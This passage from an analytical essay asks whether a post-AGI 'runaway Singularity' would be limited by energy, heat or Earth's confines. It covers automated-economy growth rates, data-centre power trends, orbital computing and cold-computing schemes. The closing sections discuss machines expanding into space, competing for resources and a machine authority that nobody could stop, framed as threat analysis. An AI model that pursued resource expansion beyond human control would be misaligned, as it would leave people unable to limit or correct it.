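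Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods would double roughly every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. It could grow faster if it ran its factories at emergency hours and cut the offices and services that exist only for human workers. Its maximum growth rate would then be about 1.15 a year with present energy sources (doubling every seven months) and 0.48 a year with solar power (doubling about every 17 months).

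Solar power is slower because the panels take so much energy to make. The solar industry would need about 1.6 years to generate the electricity that went into building it, including what its suppliers used. The steel industry needs only 19 days to make the steel that went into its own plants and those of its suppliers. But even unlimited energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the supply of steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

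Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of its output, and because extra factories would have nobody to run them. Robots would remove the labor shortage. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if its owners reinvested only half its output.

### Power stations that repay their energy in days

The energy payback time of a power system is the energy it takes to build, divided by the power it delivers. Today's silicon panels need about a year. The disposable plastic film described earlier, with its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about 0.9 megajoules to build for each watt delivered:

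900,000 J / 1 W = 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days

The power lines and other electrical equipment account for nearly two thirds of this.

Thermodynamics limits growth directly here, because extracting a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, set by the second law, however good the smelter is. If every material took only that minimum, the payback time would fall to 3.4 days. Existing industrial processes therefore use at most about three times the minimum energy, whereas chips use millions of times theirs.

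The 10.4 days leave out the energy that built the factories. An aluminium smelting cell that lasts a year takes 2.6 million megajoules to build, and it must run for 16 days before the energy that goes into its output matches that. In a slow economy this hardly matters. But if the economy grows at a rate of λ (lambda) per day, the average machine is only 1/λ days old and has had little time to earn back its own energy. Adding up all the factories makes the payback time 10.4 + 154λ days. Growth can't exceed one over the payback time, so the fastest rate satisfies

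λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

which gives λ = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. At that speed, the smelting cell adds more than 80 per cent to the energy behind each tonne of aluminium.

Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. In an economy that doubles every 16 days, a joule spent 16 days before a panel starts working counts as two, because it could have gone into panels that would have doubled by then. Including the time to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time from 13 days to 16. Other versions of the system, with shorter lines or no batteries, take from 9 to 23 days. With waiting and transport between factories, the range is about ten days to a month.

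### What these growth rates assume

All of these rates assume robots that can do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction. The fastest also assume that the plastic solar film can be mass-produced and that a battery catalyst will last a year, though it has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Anthropic's Claude helped design the system and estimated how light its factories could be. That estimate is a guess, but even if the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the doubling time would be only about a month.

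A bigger omission is that the 16 days cover only energy production. Chips and robots have longer supply chains, and chip factories contain some of the most complicated equipment anyone builds. Equipment in today's semiconductor industry has to run for about 235 days before it has used as much energy as it took to build, compared with 38 days in the aluminium industry. A machine economy could cover fields with solar film every few weeks and still have to wait for enough chips to be made to use the power.

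It would also have to start from the present economy, which has few robots and too few machine tools to build them quickly. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and two more years to double again. He concedes that regulation would slow this growth, but doubts that regulation could stop it everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables measure how fast machines could reproduce if their owners wanted nothing else.

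### From 55 gigawatts to one per cent of the sunlight

Going from the 55 gigawatts that data centres used in 2025 to 1.7 × 10^15 watts takes about 15 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates, and how the time would change if the ceiling were 10 per cent of the intercepted sunlight instead of 1 per cent. The first row uses the 17 per cent rate at which data centres' electricity use grew in 2025.

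| Growth | Doubling time | Time to 1% of sunlight | Time to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 4.4 years | 66 years | 81 years |
| Automated economy on solar power | 17 months | 21.5 years | 26 years |
| Automated economy on present energy sources | 7 months | 9 years | 11 years |
| Redesigned solar system | 16 days | 8 months | 10 months |

Raising the ceiling tenfold adds only 3.3 doublings, which take five years for the solar economy and less than two months at the fastest rate. Making chips ten times more efficient would also delay the date by 3.3 doublings if computing grew at a fixed rate each year. As with waste heat, the growth rate matters far more, since the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 100. This is a serious problem for the speed claim as it applies to growth, because an efficiency limit sets the final level of computing but has little effect on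 how soon growth reaches it.

The rows are simplifications. Fossil fuels couldn't power the growth in the third row to the end, and ten per cent of the sunlight is more than panels on all the land could collect. At the fastest rate, the last doubling before reaching the one per cent budget would require covering an area about the size of Mexico with panels every day.

Starting from 55 gigawatts also assumes that data centres are a separate economy that has to build everything for itself. If they could take over the 20 terawatts that humanity already uses, the remaining growth would be 85-fold, or 6.4 doublings. The solar economy would take about nine years to grow that much, but people would lose the energy they now use.

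The growth rate could also increase. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robots might at first double in number about once a year, compared with six years for their most recent doubling, and that their growth rate would itself double after every one to five doublings. If computing followed this pattern, with its growth rate doubling after every three doublings, it would complete 15 doublings in just under six years. The last three would take about three weeks each. The growth rate would then double again, so raising the ceiling tenfold would delay reaching it by only five weeks.

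### Can a limit on power rule out a runaway?

The mathematical framework that Jafari and colleagues proposed is an attempt to show when physical limits make a runaway impossible. Its central inequality, in slightly different notation, is

I′ ≤ F(I) × S(t)

Here I is capability and I′ is how fast it grows. F(I) expresses how strongly existing capability helps further improvement, and S(t) is the most improvement the hardware can support at time t. Power, memory bandwidth (how fast chips can read and write data) and the bandwidth of connections to the outside each limit the hardware, and the tightest of these limits determines S(t). For power, the paper divides the usable watts by the Landauer limit to get bit erasures per second, then multiplies by the capability gained per erased bit.

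If F grows no faster than in proportion to I, and S is finite on every date, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. But if F grows as I^2, as in the earlier example with φ = 2, it can, even with a fixed power supply. Halving the power would only delay the runaway, for example from one year away to two. Power and bandwidth limits therefore rule out a runaway only when the feedback is weak enough.

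The guarantee also doesn't rule out very fast growth. Capability that doubled every 16 days forever would not count as a runaway, because it would not become infinite in a finite time.

The power limit matters little in practice today, because chips are still so far from the Landauer limit that bandwidth would constrain a site much sooner. The paper also doesn't estimate the capability gained per erased bit, which is needed to calculate the ceiling. Reversible computing would avoid the part of the limit that comes from erasing bits.

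A more basic difficulty is that capability, as the paper measures it, could never become infinite, whatever the feedback or the power supply. The paper scores a system by how close its errors on a set of benchmarks come to the lowest achievable level, so the score can't rise further once every error reaches that level.

The proposed test for a runaway measures how steeply improvement rises with capability. Its result also depends on where the capability scale starts, although the paper claims that shifting the scale makes no difference. Exponential growth should give an exponent of 1. If someone adds 1 to every score, a system that scored 1 now scores 2, and its measured exponent becomes 2, which would signal a runaway even though its growth hasn't changed.

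One of the paper's worked examples also contains a slip. In it, investment becomes infinite on a fixed date. Capability would become infinite as well, even if the feedback is weak, because the example supplies an infinite total amount of improvement before that date. The paper concludes instead that capability stays finite if the feedback is weak.

The framework is still useful for separating feedback from resources, and a cap on power could slow a real system considerably. But showing that a runaway is impossible would require measuring the feedback in real AI research, and the paper fits none of its parameters to data.

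### How fast is computing growing now?

The International Energy Agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3 per cent. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent, according to Enlit. Efficiency gains have not reduced data centres' electricity use, because more people use AI and some of the new uses take more energy.

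In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that data centres' electricity consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. That growth of about 14 per cent a year is slower than in 2025, so the IEA isn't forecasting an explosion. It expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption over the same period. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the agency's November 2026 outlook also has total consumption doubling by 2030, to a slightly higher 1,000 terawatt-hours.

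Shortages are part of the reason. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the IEA expects memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging (joining several chips into one processor) to remain scarce for years. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can supply. According to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, renewable power projects take one to five years to build, and new transmission lines can take three to five times as long.

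These delays come from how slowly people build things, not from the Landauer limit or a lack of sunlight. Automation is supposed to speed up building, so the delays are better evidence about the next few years than about an economy run by robots.

The combined capacity of 93 large AI data centres tracked by the IEA rose tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, Asianet Newsable reports. That is a doubling about every seven months, or a continuous growth rate of 1.15 a year, which happens to match the maximum rate for an automated economy with present energy sources.

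But these data centres can grow that fast only because the rest of the economy supplies their chips, turbines and builders. If they kept growing at this rate, within about six years they would need as much energy as all of humanity uses now, so the factories and power stations that supply them would have to start growing almost as fast. Completing the 93 sites would bring their capacity to about 50 gigawatts, only one and a half more doublings.

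## Would growth stop at Earth?

At the growth rate Binder calculates for an automated economy on solar power, computing would use one per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts after 21.5 years. At the same rate, it would take another 38 doublings, or 53 years, to use the Sun's whole output. A shortage of sunlight therefore wouldn't confine a runaway Singularity to a small share of Earth for long. It would stay within that share only if the machines preferred to or something stopped them.

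### Why fast minds might turn inward

Cannell's case for staying on Earth begins with communication delays, which he compares with the millisecond or so a neuron takes to fire. For hunter-gatherers, news took months to cross a continent, more than a billion times as long. Groups invented customs and words faster than they could share them, so their languages and cultures drifted apart. A message now crosses the world in about a quarter of a second, only a few hundred times as long as a neuron takes to fire, and cultures have begun to converge.

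Faster minds would reverse this. To minds running a million times faster than ours, distant places would seem about as far apart as they did before the telegraph, and at a billion times faster, as far apart as they did in prehistory. A seven-month flight to Mars would feel like 580,000 years at the lower speed. Cannell argues that each increase in speed makes an expedition less worthwhile compared with what the same minds could do at home, such as designing denser chips. He expects complexity to grow inwards, into smaller and faster machines.

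Sandberg's *Energy requirements of the singularity* offers another reason to expect little growth. It suggests a "quiet singularity", in which advanced thinking might run on reversible or quantum computers, or consist mostly of manipulating high-level symbols. But Sandberg notes that when something becomes cheaper and more efficient, people tend to use more of it, sometimes so much more that total consumption rises. Data centres have followed that pattern so far. He also describes an intermediate case, in which small, dense machines use up the resources around them in a local "detonation". Whether the detonations spread would depend on the machines' long-term goals.

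Inward growth also requires patience. By Cannell's own figures, if factories could produce a new generation of chips in eight hours, a mind a billion times faster than ours would experience the wait as about a million years. Inward growth has a limit too, because matter can hold only so much information in a given space.

### One group that leaves is enough

Several readers of Cannell's argument doubted that fast thinking makes a mind impatient. One pointed out that a mind bored by a slow event could switch itself off until the event was over. Another argued that how much a machine cares about the future should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can plan, regardless of how fast it thinks. A machine that expected to run for a billion years might consider a trip to Mars worth the time.

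The more damaging reply is that most minds could stay at home and the confinement claim would still fail. Suppose there are N independent groups of machines, and each has a probability p of sending something into space that can build more of itself. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If each of 1,000 groups had a one per cent chance of leaving Earth, the chance that all of them stayed would be about 0.00004. One reader imagined an isolated culture on each of Earth's 126 billion acres. Even if each culture had only a one-in-a-billion chance of wanting to leave, the chance that all of them stayed would be about 10^-55.

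This reply is weakest in its assumption that the machines are independent. If they were all copies of one system with the same goals, they might all make the same choice, and N would be close to 1. A single authority could also enforce a ban on expansion. But Cannell doubts that world governments could hold together among very fast minds, because messages would take too long to cross the planet. If he is right, the delays that discourage most minds from leaving would also make it harder to organise against the few that wanted to leave.

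Speed would, however, give an authority watching the launch sites plenty of time to decide what to do. A rocket takes about ten minutes to reach orbit, which is equivalent to 19 years of thinking for a mind a million times faster than ours.

### Earth's limits give machines a reason to leave

Supplying the one per cent budget from fusion would warm the planet by roughly one to three kelvins, and using solar panels with batteries instead would take 43 per cent of the land. Machines could keep computing in either case, but the next gigawatt on Earth would become more expensive, especially if people objected, while the cost of a gigawatt in space would stay the same. Balbi and Lingam consider three outcomes for a civilisation with growing energy use, and of these only expansion into space lets the growth continue without overheating the planet.

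Sunlight is also stronger and steadier in space. A panel in an orbit that avoids Earth's shadow receives 1,361 watts per square metre all the time, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground, so it needs no batteries for the night. It also doesn't require buying land or covering an ecosystem.

Computers in orbit would radiate most of their heat into space, but those close to Earth would still heat the planet. From 500 kilometres up, Earth fills 31 per cent of the sky, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send nearly a third of its heat towards Earth. From 36,000 kilometres, where many communications satellites orbit, the share is 0.6 per cent.

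Leaving Earth wouldn't allow exponential growth to continue forever. Sandberg points out that an expanding civilisation can't spread faster than light, so the matter within its reach grows at most with the cube of time. Each doubling of the volume it occupies takes another 26 per cent of the time it has already spent expanding. After 1,000 years, the next doubling would take 260 years. A civilisation that doubled every 17 months would have to slow down soon after it was using all the Sun's output, because even light takes more than four years to reach the next star.

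### Data centres in orbit, as of late 2026

Companies are already planning to move some computing off the planet. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed the rocket company SpaceX to operate up to a million data-centre satellites between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, which takes the licence terms from two trade publications. Each satellite would supply its computers with an average of 175 kilowatts, so the full constellation, called Starmind, would have 175 gigawatts, more than three times what the world's data centres used in 2025.

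Almost none of this orbital hardware exists yet. The prototypes now in orbit carry a single AI chip each, as TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality* reports. The licence gives SpaceX until November 2033 to put the first satellite in orbit and until November 2040 to finish. The company expects to start "as early as 2028", according to its stock-market filing, quoted in finanzen.at's *SpaceX Gets Approval for 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Mondaq's *Not Just Science Fiction* describes three other applications to the FCC, for about 51,600, 88,000 and 100,000 satellites.

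Cost is the main obstacle. In July 2026, an engineer's public cost model cited by TechTarget gave five-year costs of $51.1 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit and $15.9 billion for one on the ground. Google researchers estimated in June that power in orbit costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year at present prices, compared with $570 to $3,000 for an American data centre. They consider launch prices of $200 per kilogram plausible by the mid-2030s, which would cut the orbital figure to about $810. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has claimed that AI in orbit could be cheaper than on Earth within three years. Critics call that "optimistic", according to TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres*.

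Even at $200 per kilogram, launching 175 gigawatts of computers would cost $700 billion, not counting the solar panels. This assumes the computers would weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, as they do on the ground with their cooling and power equipment, for a total of 3.5 million tonnes. Launch capacity is also unreliable. Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that a Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November, destroying 40 satellites, and that Vulcan might not fly again for months.

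The first satellites would also suit only some kinds of work. The start-up Orbital plans to launch a test satellite in April 2027 and run already trained AI models on it. TechRadar's *Building gigawatt data centers in the US is becoming increasingly difficult* explains that separate satellites can answer separate requests, whereas training a model requires many processors to work in close coordination. A runaway Singularity that depended on training large models might therefore keep its most important computers together, on the ground or in very large structures in space.

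None of these companies is short of sunlight, since even Starmind would use power equal to only a millionth of what Earth intercepts. They complain of slow grids and permits, and Saxena reports that voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November. These obstacles have given companies a reason to look to orbit long before they reach any physical limit on Earth. Local restrictions on computing could therefore move some of it off the planet without reducing the total.

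### What colder surroundings buy

Satellites near Earth wouldn't compute more efficiently than machines on the ground. Saxena gives about 13,000 square feet of cooling panel per megawatt, which is 830 watts per square metre. A panel that radiates from both sides sheds that much heat at 292 kelvin, about room temperature, according to the fourth-power law. The sky is far colder, but a colder panel would have to be larger to shed the same heat.

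Machines farther from the Sun could run colder without refrigerators. In *Slysh haloes*, Garrett (2026) proposes that mature civilisations would put their computers there, in clouds of thin sheets that absorb sunlight on one side and radiate heat from both. He names the clouds after V. I. Slysh, who in 1985 suggested looking for cold alien structures.

Garrett shows that the very faint sunlight out there matters less than it seems to. Sunlight determines both how much power a sheet collects and how warm it becomes, so a sheet at its natural temperature needs the same area to collect a watt as to get rid of one. The table applies his formulas to such sheets, assuming their computers work at the Landauer limit. Distances are in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun.

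| Sheet's temperature | Distance from the Sun | Area per watt | Erasures per joule, compared with 300 K | Erasures per second per square metre, compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.2 | 0.0011 m² | the same | the same |
| 100 K | 11 | 0.09 m² | 3 times as many | 1/27 |
| 30 K | 120 | 11 m² | 10 times | 1/1,000 |
| 10 K | 1,100 | 890 m² | 30 times | 1/27,000 |
| 5 K | 4,600 | 15,000 m² | 60 times | 1/240,000 |

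The background radiation that fills space is at 2.7 kelvin. A sheet at that temperature would absorb as much heat from the background as it emitted, so it could not cool the computer, however large it was. Starlight raises the practical minimum in our part of the Galaxy to about 3.5 or 4 kelvin. At that temperature, a joule would erase roughly 80 times as many bits as at 300 kelvin, compared with 110 times at 2.7 kelvin.

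Running the one per cent budget at 10 kelvin would allow 30 times more erasures per joule, but it would take sheets with 3,000 times the area of Earth's surface. That gain is modest for so much area, and better software or better chips could yield far more on Earth.

Superconducting chips might benefit more from the cold far from the Sun than the Landauer limit implies. Niobium becomes superconducting below 9.3 kelvin, which a machine could reach without a refrigerator at about 900 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Imec estimates that refrigeration multiplies the energy use of a superconducting chip on Earth by 500. Designers would still have to make the chips work slightly above the 4 kelvin at which they run now.

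News of events elsewhere would also take a long time to reach a cold machine. Light from the Sun takes over six days to reach the 10-kelvin sheets, which a mind a million times faster than ours would experience as about 17,000 years. This partly supports Cannell's argument, because the places where computing takes the least energy are also where fast minds would find communication slowest.

### Hot swarms or cold ones?

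Wright favours small, hot structures, nearly the opposite of Garrett's conclusion. He calculates that a civilisation with little material should place machines that do mechanical work about 1.6 solar radii from the Sun's centre. No known material would stay solid there, so in practice the best place is as close to the Sun as the machines can survive. Moving closer gains more from the stronger sunlight than it loses in efficiency. Using extra material for a larger, cooler structure is worthwhile only once the machines intercept most of the Sun's light, and doubling the mass then adds only about 19 per cent more computing.

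Garrett accepts these calculations but doubts that mass would be scarce. At 12 kelvin, machines using as much power as humanity does now would need about 4 × 10^13 kilograms of film, a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet, if the film weighed five grams per square metre. That seems feasible for a civilisation that can mine comets. Using the Sun's whole output would take 8 × 10^26 kilograms, which is 40 per cent of Jupiter's mass and more than a hundred times Earth's.

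Wright maximises computing per kilogram, which favours the top of the table, while Garrett maximises computing per joule, which favours the bottom. Wright's goal suits a civilisation with plenty of sunlight but little equipment, and Garrett's suits one that has already claimed all the energy it will ever get.

A runaway Singularity would be in Wright's position while it was growing. Suppose film takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, or half a megajoule per square metre. At 300 kelvin, a square metre handles 918 watts and could recover that energy in about nine minutes. At 10 kelvin, it handles about a thousandth of a watt and would need 14 years, which is too slow for an economy that doubles every 17 months. Garrett likewise expects technology to start warm and move outwards as it matures.

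Another proposal tries to have both heat and cold. A "Matrioshka brain", an idea of the writer Robert Bradbury, would surround a star with nested shells of computers, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that this gains nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit. In his formula, a shell's rate of computing is proportional to

1/T(out) − 1/T(in)

where T(in) is the temperature of the radiation it receives and T(out) is its own. For two shells at T1 and T2 around a star at T*, the sum is (1/T1 − 1/T*) + (1/T2 − 1/T1). The T1 terms cancel, leaving what the outer shell could have done alone.

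The result changes for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, as today's do, because how much they can compute depends on how much work they can extract and hardly at all on temperature. Each shell can then extract work from energy that the previous one has already used. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could do 3.6 times as much work as the star's output would allow if each joule did work only once. As chips approached the Landauer limit, the reason to build multiple shells would gradually disappear.

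### Should machines wait for a colder universe?

The universe is cooling as it expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that early civilisations may have spread through space and then gone dormant, saving their energy until the universe was colder and each joule could do more computing. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. After about 1.4 trillion years the background temperature would settle at 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, and a joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now.

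A factor of 10^30 is about 100 doublings, so waiting doubles the value of a joule only once every 14 billion years on average. A growing machine economy could double its supply of joules in 17 months. Civilisations in this scenario therefore expand first and sleep afterwards. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't support the confinement claim, because these civilisations would have taken everything they could reach before sleeping. They would also have to defend those resources and prevent their own members from using the energy early.

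*Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’*, by the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson, disputes the hypothesis's thermodynamics. A computer has to put the entropy from erased bits somewhere, but that doesn't have to be the background radiation. A heat engine running between any two objects at different temperatures can power the erasures and put the entropy into the colder one, until both reach the same temperature.

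Suppose one tank holds a tonne of water at 350 kelvin and another holds a tonne at 290. Together they can support about 4 × 10^27 bit erasures before both settle at 320 kelvin. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the universe, so it would be the same in a trillion years.

Waiting pays only after such differences have gone. If a store of matter has heat capacity C and temperature T(R), and the background is at T, the greatest number of bits it can pay to erase is

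N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T(R)/T − 1 − ln(T(R)/T))

Assuming a constant heat capacity, the two tonnes of water at 320 kelvin could power 10^32 erasures against today's background, and ten times as many once the background was ten times colder. A civilisation that cooled the water to today's background temperature, then kept cooling it in small steps as the background cooled, would gain almost nothing from the later steps. Each step yields erasures in proportion to the square of the temperature drop, so smaller steps give fewer erasures in total.

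Most of the erasures in this example still come from the last stage, so a colder universe remains valuable. But letting the two tanks even out early doesn't reduce their total energy, so the later bonus stays intact. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel conclude that a civilisation has no reason to sit idle before it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up the differences within it.

They also find that the cooling gives a civilisation another reason to expand. Even inert matter at the background temperature becomes useful, because the civilisation can build insulated containers from it and store some of today's radiation as a further reservoir. Their model is simple, and they caution that the incentive to wait may disappear in a more realistic model of the expanding universe. Whichever side of this dispute is right, the civilisation ends up taking as much as it can.

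### Does the empty sky suggest that growth stops?

If technological civilisations were common and usually expanded, astronomers might expect to see their waste heat around other stars, but they have found no confirmed case. Garrett reports that one recent project surveyed five million stars, and that follow-up observations suggest many of its candidates were dusty galaxies far behind the stars.

This is weak evidence for confinement, because nobody knows whether other civilisations have ever existed. The searches have also looked mostly for structures between 100 and 600 kelvin, and would have missed the cold ones Garrett proposes. Garrett calls his argument a suggestion, not a theorem, and allows that advanced civilisations may prefer to compute fast and hot, or may not exist.

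### What a civilisation needs and what it would take

Running three times humanity's brainpower on silicon improved 200-fold would require solar panels on 0.4 per cent of the land. Whether machines stopped there would depend on whether they had a use for more resources. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. A civilisation that valued happiness could create more happy minds, and one that valued knowledge could compute and store more of it.

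How strongly this favours expansion depends on the civilisation's goal. Going from one per cent of Earth's sunlight to the Sun's whole output multiplies the available power about 220 billion times. If a civilisation valued minds in proportion to their number, the value it achieved could grow by the same factor. If it valued every doubling of resources equally, it would gain only 38 doublings, and might reasonably decide that they weren't worth the trouble or the damage to Earth. A civilisation that wanted one particular thing and already had it would gain nothing directly.

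Even machines with such limited goals might expand for safety, because a copy of a library around another star would survive if the one on Earth burned. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation that valued contact among all its members would have little use for very distant colonies, because the expansion of the universe would eventually cut them off. That limit applies only beyond clusters of galaxies, so it gives little reason to stay on Earth.

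Competition could make machines expand even if none of them wanted to. If several groups shared the solar system and couldn't trust each other, each would have a reason to take unclaimed energy before a rival used it to become stronger. They could agree to stay small, but each would need a way to detect cheating and the power to stop it. Growth would therefore stop at Earth only if practically all the machines were content with little and felt safe with little, or if someone could restrain those that weren't.

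Growth might stop at Earth if people built machines with limited goals or kept enough control to limit the growth themselves. A single machine authority could also limit it, and would have no rivals. But if that authority had a use for more energy, nobody would be left to stop it from taking the Sun's.
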